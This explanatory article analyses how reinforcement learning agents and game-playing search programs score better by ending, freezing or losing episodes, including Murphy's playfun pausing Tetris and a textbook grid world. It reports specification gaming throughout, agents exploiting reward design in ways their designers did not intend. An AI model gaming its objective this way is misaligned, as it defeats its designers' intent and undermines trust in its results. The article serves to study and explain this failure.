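# Episode-ending exploits in classical reinforcement learning and game-playing programs

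## How ending an episode can earn more than finishing the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designers attach to what happens, such as points in a game, metres walked by a simulated robot, or a penalty for hitting a wall. The designers hope that the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour they want, but sometimes it isn't. *Specification gaming* is the usual name for satisfying a stated objective in a way its designer did not intend.

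Some programs have scored best by quitting early, by freezing the game so it could never end, or by losing on purpose. One paused Tetris permanently just before it would have lost. Others, playing the Atari game Road Runner, died to replay an easy level. Some of these programs only search ahead through possible moves instead of learning by reinforcement, but the same comparison of total rewards applies to them, and reinforcement learning has the clearest terms for describing it.

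### Rewards, returns and the worth of stopping

Researchers call the learner the *agent*. At each time step, the agent is in some *state* (the position of the pieces on a board, the angle of a pole), takes an *action*, and receives a reward and a new state. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. An *episode* is one run of the task, from a starting state until it ends or is cut off, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over that episode. Learning means looking for the policy with the highest expected return.

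Designers often give later rewards less weight. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so that the rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ add up to r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃. At γ = 1 there is no discounting, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps of delay and 0.84 after 17, a mild incentive to finish sooner.

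An episode ends when the agent reaches a *terminal state*. The agent collects no further reward after that, so the value of a terminal state is zero by convention. Theorists often treat a terminal state as an *absorbing state*, which leads only back to itself and always gives a reward of 0, because the return is the same.

An agent collects no reward after an episode ends, so its return from that point is zero. This is neutral only if the returns from continuing are centred on zero, and usually they are not. If every step carries a negative reward, zero is the highest return available, whereas if every step carries a positive reward, it is the lowest. The designer's choice of rewards therefore determines how attractive it is to end the episode, even if nobody considered that when choosing them.

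Suppose an agent can either end the episode now for a payoff E or continue, collecting r on this step and reaching a state from which the best expected return is V. An agent that maximises return ends the episode when E is greater than r + γV, where γ is the discount factor. Finishing the task affects this choice only through the reward the designer assigned to it, and only to the extent that this reward contributes to V.

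Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of this for an idealised agent that knows from the start exactly how its environment works, so the result can't be due to a failure of learning. They define death as the point after which the agent sees nothing and does nothing, and show that for such an agent this is equivalent to entering an absorbing state with reward 0. They exclude situations in which every action is worth 0. If no reward is negative, some available action is then worth more than 0, so the agent avoids certain death, which is worth exactly 0. If the whole range of rewards is shifted down to between −1 and 0, every way of continuing is worth less than 0, and the agent takes whatever action leads to death. Such a shift ordinarily lowers the value of every option equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, but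 here death stays at 0 while the other values fall. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later paper on the same class of agents, restates both the equivalence and the conclusion about negative rewards.

### A corridor with a pit

A small example shows how little it takes. An agent stands in a corridor. Fifteen steps one way is a goal worth +10. Two steps the other way is a pit, which ends the episode and carries no penalty of its own. If the agent reaches neither, the episode closes after 100 steps. There is no discounting. The designer would like the agent to hurry and so charges it 1 for every step. (A fixed reward per step is a *living reward*; a negative one is a *living penalty*.)

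Walking to the goal now returns 10 − 15 = −5, while walking into the pit returns −2, the best return available in this corridor. The agent therefore walks into the pit and dies, even though the designer meant the penalty to make it reach the goal faster.

Adding 1 to the reward for every step makes each step worth 0, so reaching the goal returns 10 and wandering returns 0. Adding 2 instead makes each step worth +1. Reaching the goal then returns 25, but wandering until the time limit returns 100, so the agent stalls. If it can see the clock, it can get 110 by idling first and reaching the goal on the hundredth step, which the designer didn't intend either.

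| Reward per step | Walk to the goal (15 steps) | Walk into the pit (2 steps) | Wander to the limit (100 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | −2 | −100 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 25 | 2 | 100 |

*Termination bias* is the tendency to end episodes early because continuing adds negative reward, and *survival bias* is the tendency to prolong them because continuing adds positive reward. The corridor produces both biases with the same goal and pit.

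With a reward of r per step, the goal returns 10 + 15r, the pit 2r and wandering 100r. The goal beats the pit when r is above −10/13, or about −0.77, and it beats wandering when r is below 10/85, or about 0.12. If the agent can time its arrival, the upper limit drops to 0, because any positive reward per step makes delay worthwhile. A penalty of 0.5 per step would have worked, since the goal would return 2.5 and the pit −1. But a living penalty that works in one maze may fail in another. If the goal were 30 steps away, the same penalty would send the agent into the pit again, because the goal would return −5 and the pit −1.

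### What a constant does to the return

Adding a constant c to the reward on each of N steps changes the undiscounted return by cN. With discounting, it changes the return by c + γc + … + γ^(N−1)c = c(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ). In the corridor, N depends on the policy. It is 2 for entering the pit, 15 for reaching the goal and 100 for wandering. Adding the constant therefore favours long episodes when c is positive and short ones when c is negative.

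Adding a constant c to the reward at every step doesn't change the ranking of policies if every episode lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does, because every return rises by the same amount. The same holds for a task that never ends, where every return rises by c/(1 − γ). A well-known textbook exercise asks whether adding a constant would also leave a maze-running task unchanged. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) in effect answers this with a grid world in which the agent loses 1 on every step until it reaches a goal. If the −1 is changed to +1, or to any other positive number, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

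One way to obtain a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit rewards to the answers, assuming that people favour the clip with the higher total reward. Because the two clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals by the same amount. The answers therefore carry no information about the constant, and the fitted rewards may include any value of it. In episodic grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that this method performed catastrophically badly unless they added a stopgap correction. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that one possible cause is the arbitrary constant, which can change whether ending the episode is desirable.

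Discounting weakens the effect but does not remove it. In the corridor at +1 per step and γ = 0.99, reaching the goal returns about 22.7 and wandering about 63.4, so the agent still stalls. At γ = 0.8, the goal returns slightly more than wandering, 5.3 against 5.0, but the +10 is then worth only 0.44 at the starting point. At −1 per step and the same γ, the pit still returns more than the goal, −1.8 against about −4.4.

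### Ending, freezing and losing a life

The pit and the stalling have opposite causes, and a third kind of case needs separating from both.

An agent ends an episode by reaching a terminal state. This earns more than continuing when the reward for stopping exceeds the value of future rewards. An agent can also freeze an episode by keeping it open while preventing any progress. Freezing helps the agent when idle steps earn reward, or when they carry no penalty and the next real event would be a loss. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) reports a mild case of freezing in simulated robots being trained to move. With γ = 1 and no information about the time remaining, a standard algorithm learned to stay actively in place, where it could at least collect the bonus for staying alive.

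Many video games give the player several lives, and losing one returns the player to an earlier point while the score stands and play continues. If the episode runs until the last life is lost, losing an earlier life moves the agent to another state, whose value depends on the rewards it can collect from there. Some experimenters instead end the training episode at every lost life, so the value after any lost life is zero. Whether losing a life benefits the agent can therefore depend on how the experimenter defines an episode, even when the game is the same.

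Time limits raise a similar difficulty. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, separates two signals that the interface's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly distinguish. *Termination* means the agent has reached a state that ends the episode, such as success or failure. *Truncation* means a time limit stopped an episode that could have continued. The learning algorithm should count future reward as 0 after termination, but after truncation it should use its own estimate of the reward that would have followed the last state, a step known as *bootstrapping*. The paper gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, a crash just beyond the line doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If crossing the line only truncates the episode, the agent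 has reason to drive as though the race continued, which is slower and safer. Newer software such as *Jaxnasium* (2026) also returns the two signals separately, as do recent versions of the older library Gymnax.

The correct signal depends on what the time limit is for. If the limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues argue, the agent needs to observe the time remaining, because two states that look identical may lead to very different future rewards. In their toy problem, an agent gets 0 for waiting and +1 for jumping, but jumping lands it in a trap where it gets -1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, which an agent can't learn without a clock. When they gave a clock to a simulated one-legged hopper, it learned to throw itself forward as time ran out and finish by falling, to gain extra distance. Falling at the end lost it no future reward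 because no steps remained. If the limit is only a convenience of training, treating it as a real ending is a mistake, and in their view a common one, because it leaves out the reward the agent would have gone on to collect.

### The best move and the best move found

At −1 per step, entering the pit in the corridor is optimal, as we can check by comparing its return with that of every alternative. In most real tasks, the alternatives can't all be listed. An agent that keeps ending its episodes may have found the best policy under a badly chosen reward, or it may not have found a better policy yet. In the first case the reward needs to change, while in the second the agent needs to explore more, and neither fix solves the other problem.

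*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool, uses a five-by-five grid with a goal worth +10 eight steps from the start, pits four steps from the start, a penalty of 0.1 per step and a discount factor (γ) of 0.95. The agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. A pit normally carries a penalty of 10. When Jueng changed this to a reward of +5, the trained agent walked into a pit in all ten runs.

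Under the edited reward, the optimal policy still goes to the goal, although Jueng at first took the agent's behavior for a simple case of a bad reward. The grid is small enough for a computer to work out this policy exactly. After discounting and step penalties, the goal is worth 6.38 from the start and the pit only about 4.0. The agent missed the better option because the pit was closer, and falling into it ended the episode before the agent could find the goal. A habit of ending episodes early also cuts off the experience that would correct it.

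A pit reward of R, four steps away, is worth 0.857R − 0.285 at the start. This value passes 6.38 at the tipping point, R = 7.774. With the pit at +20, the optimal value at the start is 16.86, obtained by going to the nearest pit, and the agent again did this in all ten runs. The two sets of runs look the same, so distinguishing them requires the calculation.

Early endings can also trap methods that improve a policy by small adjustments. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) balanced a simulated pendulum using a controller with one adjustable number, so that they could plot the average cost across the whole range of settings. The cost increases with leaning and effort, and the best setting is near −0.1. When they ended every episode in which the pendulum leaned too far, a second dip in the cost appeared near 0.5, where the controller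 drives the pendulum out of bounds and so stops the cost from accumulating. This dip is a local optimum, better than nearby settings but not the best overall, and a search that begins close to it may well stay there.

In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) took a simulated double pendulum that earns positive reward while it stays up and subtracted 10, the maximum, from the reward at every step, so that no step's reward could exceed zero. Over 12 random seeds, one algorithm's average score fell from about 5,501 to 36, and another's fell from about 8,662 to 36. Kobayashi also ran three trials on a real robot, a chain of motor units hanging from a bar. Every step of swinging had a negative reward, and an episode ended in failure when a motor drew more than 1 ampere. When the value after failure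 was set to zero, as is usual, the robot learned to fail as fast as possible.

Kobayashi treats these as estimation errors, where the zero makes failure look better than it is, and claims that subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That second claim is wrong when episodes vary in length, as the grid world of Knox and colleagues shows. Under the shifted reward, a pendulum that balances imperfectly loses a little on every step it stays up, so falling quickly to stop the losses may be optimal for the reward as written. The scores hardly varied between seeds, but this doesn't establish that falling is optimal, because Jueng's agents just as consistently chose a pit that was not worth entering.

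## The program that paused Tetris instead of losing

The best-known case of a program pausing a game to avoid losing is a 2013 run of Nintendo's Tetris, though the program did not use reinforcement learning. In *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, Murphy (2013) describes two programs he wrote to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s home console, without building in knowledge of any particular game. *Learnfun* takes a short recording of a person playing and infers what counts as progress. *Playfun* then searches for button presses that produce more of that progress.

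Playfun works much as a chess program does. It can rewind its copy of the game, so it tries many continuations, compares where they lead and keeps the best. It receives no reward during play and doesn't produce a policy that could play a new game without searching again. In *Learnfun and Playfun*, the abstract of a conference talk, Murphy describes one program that deduces what "winning" is and another that searches for the button presses that "win" the most. The method is therefore search over a learned objective. Playfun adjusts how often it tries particular presses during a run, but it doesn't change the objective that learnfun produced.

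### What learnfun takes from a recording

The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and its games usually store each important fact at a fixed location. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, and others hold the current world and the level within it. Murphy ran the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. In the emulator, the same button presses always give the same result, and he could read the whole memory after each frame, 60 times per second of play. Learnfun ignores the picture and sound, and is based on the assumption that winning always means some value in memory goes up.

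A single byte is often not enough to measure progress. After level 4 of world 1, Mario enters level 1 of world 2, so the level number falls although he has advanced. The pair of world and level does rise if the world is compared first: (w₁, ℓ₁) is lower than (w₂, ℓ₂) if w₁ < w₂, or if w₁ = w₂ and ℓ₁ < ℓ₂. Mathematicians call this a *lexicographic ordering* because dictionaries sort words by the same rule. It extends to any number of bytes. The first location on the list where two memories differ determines which memory is lower.

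Learnfun builds these lists one location at a time, starting from an empty list. It can add a byte to the end only if each memory in the recording still ranks at least as high as the one before it. The new byte must also rise at least once between two successive memories that the earlier bytes leave tied. Learnfun picks one of the qualifying bytes at random, adds it, and repeats until none qualifies. A byte that never rises in the recording therefore can't enter any ordering.

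Real play includes setbacks, such as when Mario has to walk left to get round an obstacle. Learnfun therefore makes many orderings from different slices of the recording. It makes 50 from the whole recording, three from each tenth, and others from memory snapshots spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 frames apart. The orderings from spaced snapshots pick up slow progress and skip over brief reversals.

An ordering that rises throughout its own slice may fall elsewhere, so each one gets a weight. Learnfun lists the distinct values that the ordering takes over the whole recording, sorts them from lowest to highest, and converts each memory into its position on that list, a fraction between 0 and 1. Murphy calls this fraction VF, for "value fraction", and the weight is simply

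VF(last memory) − VF(first memory).

Learnfun gives a weight close to 1 to an ordering that starts at the bottom of its range and finishes at the top. If an ordering finishes lower than it started, learnfun sets its weight to 0, so it has no further effect.

Murphy's ideal ordering has its lowest value on the first frame and its highest on the last, and rises steadily in between. Many NES games store values that rise this way whether the player is doing well or badly, such as a counter of elapsed frames or a cursor marking how far the music has played. The weighting formula doesn't distinguish these from real progress.

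### How playfun picks the next ten frames

The controller has eight buttons, which allow 256 combinations on each frame. Murphy first had the program choose whichever combination raised the objective most on the next frame. At best, Mario twitched in place, because one frame's input rarely affects anything so soon. Murphy then cut the inputs of the human recording into ten-frame fragments, a sixth of a second each, which he calls *motifs*. The program, playfun, assembles its play from these motifs and tries common ones more often than rare ones. It can therefore press any button the person pressed during the recording, including START, which pauses a game in progress.

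With motifs alone, Mario was bad at avoiding danger. By the time he is about to touch an enemy, it is usually too late to jump, so Playfun has to judge a move by what can follow it. It keeps a pool of 40 candidate *futures*, which are sequences of button presses 50 to 800 frames long (about 0.8 to 13 seconds). It draws 35 of them according to the motifs' weights and five entirely at random. Each round then goes as follows.

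1. Playfun cuts the first ten frames off every future. These openings are the candidates for the next move, and random motifs replace any duplicates.
2. For each candidate it restores the saved game, plays the ten frames and runs all 40 futures from there. It compares the memory at the end of each with the memory at the start.
3. Each candidate gets an optimistic score, which counts the futures in which the orderings go up and can't fall below 0. Playfun commits to the candidate with the highest score.
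4. Each future gets a total over all the candidates, with falls counted against it. Playfun drops the five worst futures, replaces seven more with altered copies of the best one, and lengthens the rest with fresh motifs.

That is up to 1,600 trial runs for a sixth of a second of play. On a high-end desktop, 16 seconds of play took about an hour to compute. Playfun also occasionally revisits several hundred frames it has already played and replaces them if it finds a better sequence.

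Murphy's program had a habit of standing still long before he tried it on Tetris. An early version judged each position by the worst of its random futures, which made Mario jump over enemies well but hesitate in front of pits. In later versions, the motif "press no buttons" sometimes took over until every future in the pool consisted of waiting. Waiting usually improved some ordering a little, because the frame counters and the music cursor kept moving. Murphy stopped any one motif from filling the pool by limiting how far a motif's weight could rise or fall and keeping some futures random, but neither change addressed why waiting scored well.

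### The run and the evidence for it

In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a well. A completed row disappears, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Playfun began by switching between the menu and the title screen for several seconds. Once the game started, it completed no lines, and Murphy judged its placement of pieces worse than random. It made a few sensible moves as the well filled up, probably because some of the futures it simulated now reached the end of the game. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, playfun pressed START and left the game paused.

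Murphy suspects that playfun stacked pieces badly because of how the game awards points. Each placed piece earns a few, so placing them quickly looks like progress. A row is ten squares wide, so it takes at least three well-placed pieces to clear a row, and playfun was searching for such a sequence among 40 strings of half-random button presses.

Computers can play Nintendo's Tetris well. The program in *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* runs in the same emulator and goes past level 30, far enough for the score to reach its maximum. In *My quest to see all of Tetris*, Grieser (2026) describes using the automated search of his employer, the software company Antithesis, to try to pass through every level until the counter rolls over from 255 to 0. Both projects used an objective designed for Tetris, which Murphy had ruled out because he wanted one crude method for every game.

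These programs also help settle whether the pause was optimal. Some of the orderings that learnfun derived for Tetris jump whenever a piece lands, which suggests to Murphy that they include the score. If so, a player who kept clearing lines would have done much better than playfun by playfun's own measure, and the whole run was far from optimal. Pausing was probably the best move left in the final position, but only because the program's earlier moves had ruined that position. Better search would have delayed the crisis, but the program could still have pressed START whenever every continuation within 800 frames ended in a lost game.

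The evidence that the pause happened is good, even though Murphy published his paper at a joke conference, held at Carnegie Mellon University on 1 April. It appeared in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2013* (2013), which also contains mock reviews. Murphy states in a disclaimer that the work is "100% real". He released the source code and videos, and because the emulator is deterministic, the file of button presses that playfun saves will reproduce a run exactly.

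The evidence for why it happened is much thinner. Murphy says the Tetris result came from the first time he ran the program on a brief recording, with settings tuned for Super Mario Bros. He reports no second run, no run without START and no log of which bytes changed during the pause. He qualifies his explanations with "probably" or "may be", and the limited evidence justifies that caution.

### Why the pause came out ahead

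Playfun could pause only because Murphy had pressed START while making the recording, to get through the several screens of menus that open Tetris. That press went into the motifs along with his other inputs.

An example with invented numbers reproduces the pattern of the run and helps explain why pausing scored better than playing. Suppose learnfun had found just three orderings, each with weight 1. The first follows a clock that runs even while the game is paused, and the second follows the points. The third rose when the recording moved from the menus into the game, and it falls if the game returns to the menus. Suppose too that losing clears the points and returns the game to the menus within the span of a future.

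| What follows | Clock | Points | Stage | Net change | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a piece and survive | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Pause | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Place a piece and lose | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

As long as the program can keep playing without losing, it rates placing a piece above pausing, so it keeps stacking. Once every way of playing on leads to a loss, pausing is the best option left. This would explain why it paused so late. An objective that simply rewarded waiting would have made it pause at the first piece.

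The clock matters less than it may seem to, but it does matter. It adds 1 to every row of the table, which leaves the ranking unchanged because every candidate takes ten frames and the same 40 futures follow it. What the clock does is lift the pause above zero. Without it the net changes would be 1, 0 and −2, and because the optimistic score stops at zero, pausing and losing would tie. (This takes the score to ignore any future with a net fall, which fits Murphy's description, though he leaves out the exact formula.)

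The clock has a stronger effect when playfun revises what it has already played, because the replacement can be shorter than the original. Murphy notes that in games where an ordering includes a frame counter or the music cursor, a shorter sequence always scores below an otherwise equivalent longer one. During these revisions, the clock acts like a positive living reward.

Murphy mentions the music cursor when discussing Bubble Bobble, another game in which playfun paused. He writes that paused states "probably look like modest progress" because such memory locations keep advancing. He never applies this explanation to the Tetris pause, so doing so is an inference. It has some support, since his graph of the Tetris orderings appears to include frame counters that climb smoothly throughout the recording. But the recording is of a person playing, so the graph can't show whether those counters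 also run during a pause.

The supposed penalty for losing is also an inference. In the same graph, the first fifth of the recording, where Murphy was going through the menus, looks very different from the rest, so returning to the menus would plausibly undo some of the orderings' gains. But playfun began this run by repeatedly leaving the menu for the title screen, so any penalty for going backwards can't have been large at that stage.

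In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, an early forum thread about Murphy's program, a player of emulated games called Patashu proposed giving steadily less weight to any value that rises no matter what, as a clock does. Patashu then objected that such a value may stop rising while the character is dying, and that at that point it does distinguish good play from bad. This would never show up in a recording with few deaths. If the Tetris counters stop or reset when the game is lost, the clock directly favours pausing, and the table understates the clock's effect.

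Playfun commits to at most ten frames of input at a time, so it kept the game paused by finding, six times a second, that staying paused still scored best, not by making the single decision that the word "indefinitely" in accounts of the run suggests. The way it manages its pool of futures probably helped. A future with another START press would resume the game and lead to a loss, so it would score poorly and be among the first dropped. That would leave mostly futures that kept the game paused.

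In this version of Tetris, the timing of a pause affects which piece comes next. In *trapmix21's NES Tetris "Pause Manipulation Showcase" in 01:34.86*, trapmix21 demonstrated this by trying different frames until the wanted piece appeared. A pause of the right length might therefore have given playfun a different piece, but with the pile already at the top, probably no piece would have helped.

### "To avoid losing"

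Most people learned of the case through a one-line summary. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a widely used master list, says that the algorithm pauses the game indefinitely "to avoid losing". The games site Kotaku wrote that the program was trying to get as high a score as possible and paused "to prevent itself from ever losing". Murphy may have encouraged this reading. He ends his account with "the only winning move is not to play", a military computer's line from the 1983 film *WarGames*.

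The summary describes the result fairly, since the game never ended, but it misdescribes what the program was optimising. Learnfun's objective has no term for losing. It consists of lists of bytes that went up while Murphy played, so a lost game counts against a move only if it lowers some of those bytes before the simulated future ends.

Murphy ran into this limitation in Super Mario Bros. When Mario dies, the memory hardly changes until the screen between lives appears and the game returns him to the last checkpoint. The longest futures playfun considers therefore have to extend past the gap between death and restart, or else, Murphy writes, the algorithm "cannot properly avoid death".

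Kotaku's version also doesn't explain the pause. The site agrees with Murphy that the program stacked pieces hastily for points, but a player who cares only about the final score gains nothing by pausing, because the points already earned stand when the game ends and a paused game adds none.

Part of this case still belongs on a list of specification gaming. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the master list, restricts it to behaviour that is clearly a hack and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal. That rules out Playfun's stacking, which was merely suboptimal. The pause fits better, and it also meets the definition in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The example is unusual because nobody wrote the specification. Murphy chose a rule for deriving one, and that rule included clocks along with every other value that rose.

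### Lives, pits and pauses in other games

Playfun mostly showed no tendency to avoid losing in the other games that Murphy tried with the same settings, which suggests that it had no general tendency to do so.

The plainest case is from Super Mario Bros. While writing the paper, Murphy found and fixed a mistake in how learnfun weighted its orderings, and play improved at once. Mario got through level 2 of world 1, which had held Murphy up for about six weekends, and immediately jumped into the first pit of level 3. Murphy believes that the jump was the best future in the pool. Dying set Mario back only one screen, the other futures were probably making little headway, and the objective did not include the number of lives.

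Learnfun's rules explain that omission. The byte for lives can enter an ordering only if it goes up during the recording, which requires the player to earn an extra life at a useful moment. If the person plays carefully and briefly, without gaining or losing a life, the byte stays constant and learnfun ignores it, so the program doesn't learn the player's caution.

Playfun threw away its early lives in Bubble Bobble. Losing a life returns the character to the corner of the screen almost at once, so dying is a quick way to travel. Murphy saw the same behavior in other games with a short delay before the restart. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists it separately, as dying in order to teleport. Atari agents trained by reinforcement learning have also died on purpose.

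On its last life, Playfun played more cautiously and paused the game when things looked bad, once for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds. When it found a good sequence of inputs, it resumed the game, carried out the sequence and killed three monsters in quick succession. It went on to reach level 5, whereas Murphy's own recording stops at the beginning of level 4.

The pause in Bubble Bobble was useful because the search kept running while the game stood still. Each round of playfun cuts ten frames off every future, drops some futures and adds new material to others. Over a thousand frames, or a hundred rounds, the program made about 1,200 replacements during the pause, 12 per round. Cutting frames off the front also shifts the timing, so a jump planned too late may come at the right moment when play resumes. In Tetris the same process could run indefinitely and find nothing, because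 no sequence of button presses would empty a full well.

A defender of the popular summary could fairly reply that losing a life is not the same as losing the game. Playfun gave up lives while it had some to spare and protected the last one, as a program that avoided only the final defeat would. Bubble Bobble is consistent with that explanation, but it is also consistent with the assumption that the end of a game changes far more of memory than the loss of a life does. The second explanation has the advantage of not requiring an aversion to defeat.

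Pac-Man separates the two explanations better. Playfun dodged ghosts skillfully, slipping through tiny gaps between them. Eventually Pac-Man was so far from the remaining dots that none of the futures Playfun simulated reached one. With no way to raise the objective, he ran into the ghosts and died on the first level with 13 dots uneaten. A program designed to survive would have kept dodging. In Hudson's Adventure Island, a running and jumping game, the hero sometimes leapt into holes, probably for the same reason as Mario. He lost his last life by jumping into a skull ringed with fireballs.

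The summaries describe a later case in the same terms. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, which cites a video Murphy made in 2014, playfun was about to lose a game of ice hockey when it exploited a bug that made one of the opposing players vanish, forcing a draw. That may well be what happened, but "about to lose" describes the position as a spectator would see it. The entry leaves open whether the bytes in playfun's orderings reflected the coming defeat.

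### Murphy's ideas for the START button

Murphy considered the pausing a nuisance. He stopped the Bubble Bobble run partly because the program was pausing so much, and he lists the START button among the problems still to solve. Banning an action is a common fix in other systems and would be the simplest one here, but Murphy wrote that he did not "feel good about simply blacklisting" the button.

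He doesn't explain why, but his design goals suggest a reason. Playfun is supposed to work on any game without built-in knowledge of it, and a rule against START would build in a fact about what the button does. A program that could never press START might also never begin playing, since both Tetris and Bubble Bobble need it to get from the menus into the game. Allowing START only in the menus would require specifying where the menus end, separately for each game.

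In Bubble Bobble, pausing gave playfun more time to search. Murphy suggests getting the same benefit without pressing any buttons, by letting playfun skip a turn. One of the candidates for the next ten frames would be empty, and if playfun chose it, the game would stay where it was while playfun discarded poor futures and tried new ones.

This seems right for Bubble Bobble, but it would do little for Tetris, where START would still be among the motifs and pausing would still score better than losing. Even if Murphy removed the button as well, playfun's search could still stall the game by skipping turns forever in the final position, since a skipped turn also keeps the losing piece from landing.

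Two of Murphy's other proposals address the cause more directly. Playfun revises only a window of fixed length. One proposal is to have it return to earlier and earlier points when its options run out, until it finds a good future. A Tetris player in trouble needs this because the mistakes that filled the well were made many pieces earlier.

The other is to let an ordering include bytes for which lower is better. Murphy had needed this for a game based on the film *The Karate Kid*, where winning means reducing the opponent's health, but learnfun could follow only numbers that rise. In Tetris, such a byte might hold the height of the pile, if the game stores it. Murphy thought the idea promising but risky, because if a byte can count in either direction, learnfun can find orderings that fit almost any short recording, and many of them have nothing to do with playing well.

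## The grid-world agent that takes the nearest exit, even a bad one

It is not entirely clear how much of the pause in Murphy's Tetris run came from the objective and how much from a weak search. A small enough task removes that doubt, because a computer can work out the best policy exactly. The standard example is a twelve-cell grid in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. If the living penalty is large enough, the best policy is to leave by an exit worth −1.

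### The grid and its rules

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | | | exit, +1 |
| 2 | | wall | | exit, −1 |
| 1 | start | | | |

Cells are labeled by column and then row, with the start at (1,1) and the bad exit at (4,2). *Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 of the book's third edition, gives the rules. The episode ends when the agent enters either exit. In each of the other nine open cells, the agent collects a living reward r and then tries to move up, down, left or right. The book first sets r at −0.04 and applies no discount, so an agent that reaches the good exit after ten steps has a return of 0.6.

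The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side, at a right angle, with probability 0.1 each. If it hits a wall or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is. The plan "up, up, right, right, right" would always reach the good exit if moves were reliable, but here it works only about 33% of the time, so the agent needs a policy that covers every cell.

The value of a cell is its reward plus the average value of the cells its best move may lead to. This gives one equation per cell. *Value iteration* solves these equations by starting from a guess and recalculating every value from its neighbours until the numbers settle. In each cell, the best policy picks the move with the highest average value. The method uses the rules of the grid directly, so no agent has to learn by exploring.

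### From rushing out to never leaving

The third edition reports the optimal policy for four ranges of r. The figures differ slightly between editions.

| Living reward r (third edition) | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Go to the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and risk slipping into the bad one |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Go to the good exit and never risk the bad one |
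| Above 0 | Avoid both exits forever |

According to the book, six other policies are optimal for values of r in the gaps between these ranges. The original −0.04 falls into one of the gaps. At that value, an agent in (3,1) goes left and takes the long way round the wall because the shorter route, up through (3,2), passes next to the bad exit.

This decision is close. Solving the equations for both routes from (3,1) shows that the long way takes 8.4 moves on average and ends in the bad exit 2.6% of the time, while the shortcut takes 4.1 moves and ends there 12% of the time. The shortcut's extra risk lowers the expected reward by about 0.19, since the bad exit gives 2 less than the good one, but the long way takes about 4.3 more moves. The two routes are therefore equally good at r = −0.045, just below the book's value.

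When r is very close to zero, the penalty for each move is so small that the best policy is to avoid the bad exit even if that wastes moves. In (4,1), directly under the bad exit, the best move is down, into the edge of the grid. The agent stays put until a slip carries it left, which takes ten moves on average. In (3,2) it pushes against the wall on its left until it slips up or down. With this policy, an agent starting at (1,1) always reaches the good exit, in 7.7 moves on average. When r is −0.04, the optimal policy takes an average of 6.7 moves, but 1.4% of episodes end in the bad exit.

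When r is positive, the same moves let the agent stay in the grid forever. Any policy that avoids both exits collects an infinite total reward, so all such policies are equally good. The agent in the earlier corridor example froze in the same way, but it had a time limit. The book calls a policy *proper* if it is sure to reach a terminal state and *improper* otherwise. Improper policies can make the standard algorithms fail when rewards are added up without discounting, which the book gives as a good reason to discount.

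### How bad the living penalty has to be

Without slipping, a little algebra gives the point at which the bad exit becomes the better choice. Suppose the bad exit is d₁ moves away and the good exit is d₂ moves away, with d₂ larger. The agent collects r once for each move, so the two returns are

d₁r − 1 for the bad exit and d₂r + 1 for the good exit.

The bad exit is better when d₁r − 1 > d₂r + 1. Moving the terms around gives (d₂ − d₁)r < −2, or

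r < −2/(d₂ − d₁).

The 2 is the difference between the exits' rewards, and d₂ − d₁ is the number of extra moves needed to earn it. The corridor's threshold of −10/13 has the same form, with a goal worth 10 more than the pit and 13 moves further away. Only the difference in distance matters, so two exits 100 and 101 moves away have the same threshold as two exits 1 and 2 moves away.

From the usual start, the bad exit is 4 moves away and the good exit is 5, so the agent prefers the bad exit when r is below −2. From (4,1), the bad exit is 1 move away and the good exit is 4, because the agent has to go back around the bad exit to reach the good one. The threshold there is −2/3, or about −0.67. In the other cells where the bad exit is nearer, (2,1), (3,1) and (3,2), it is nearer by one move, so the threshold is −2, as it is from the start.

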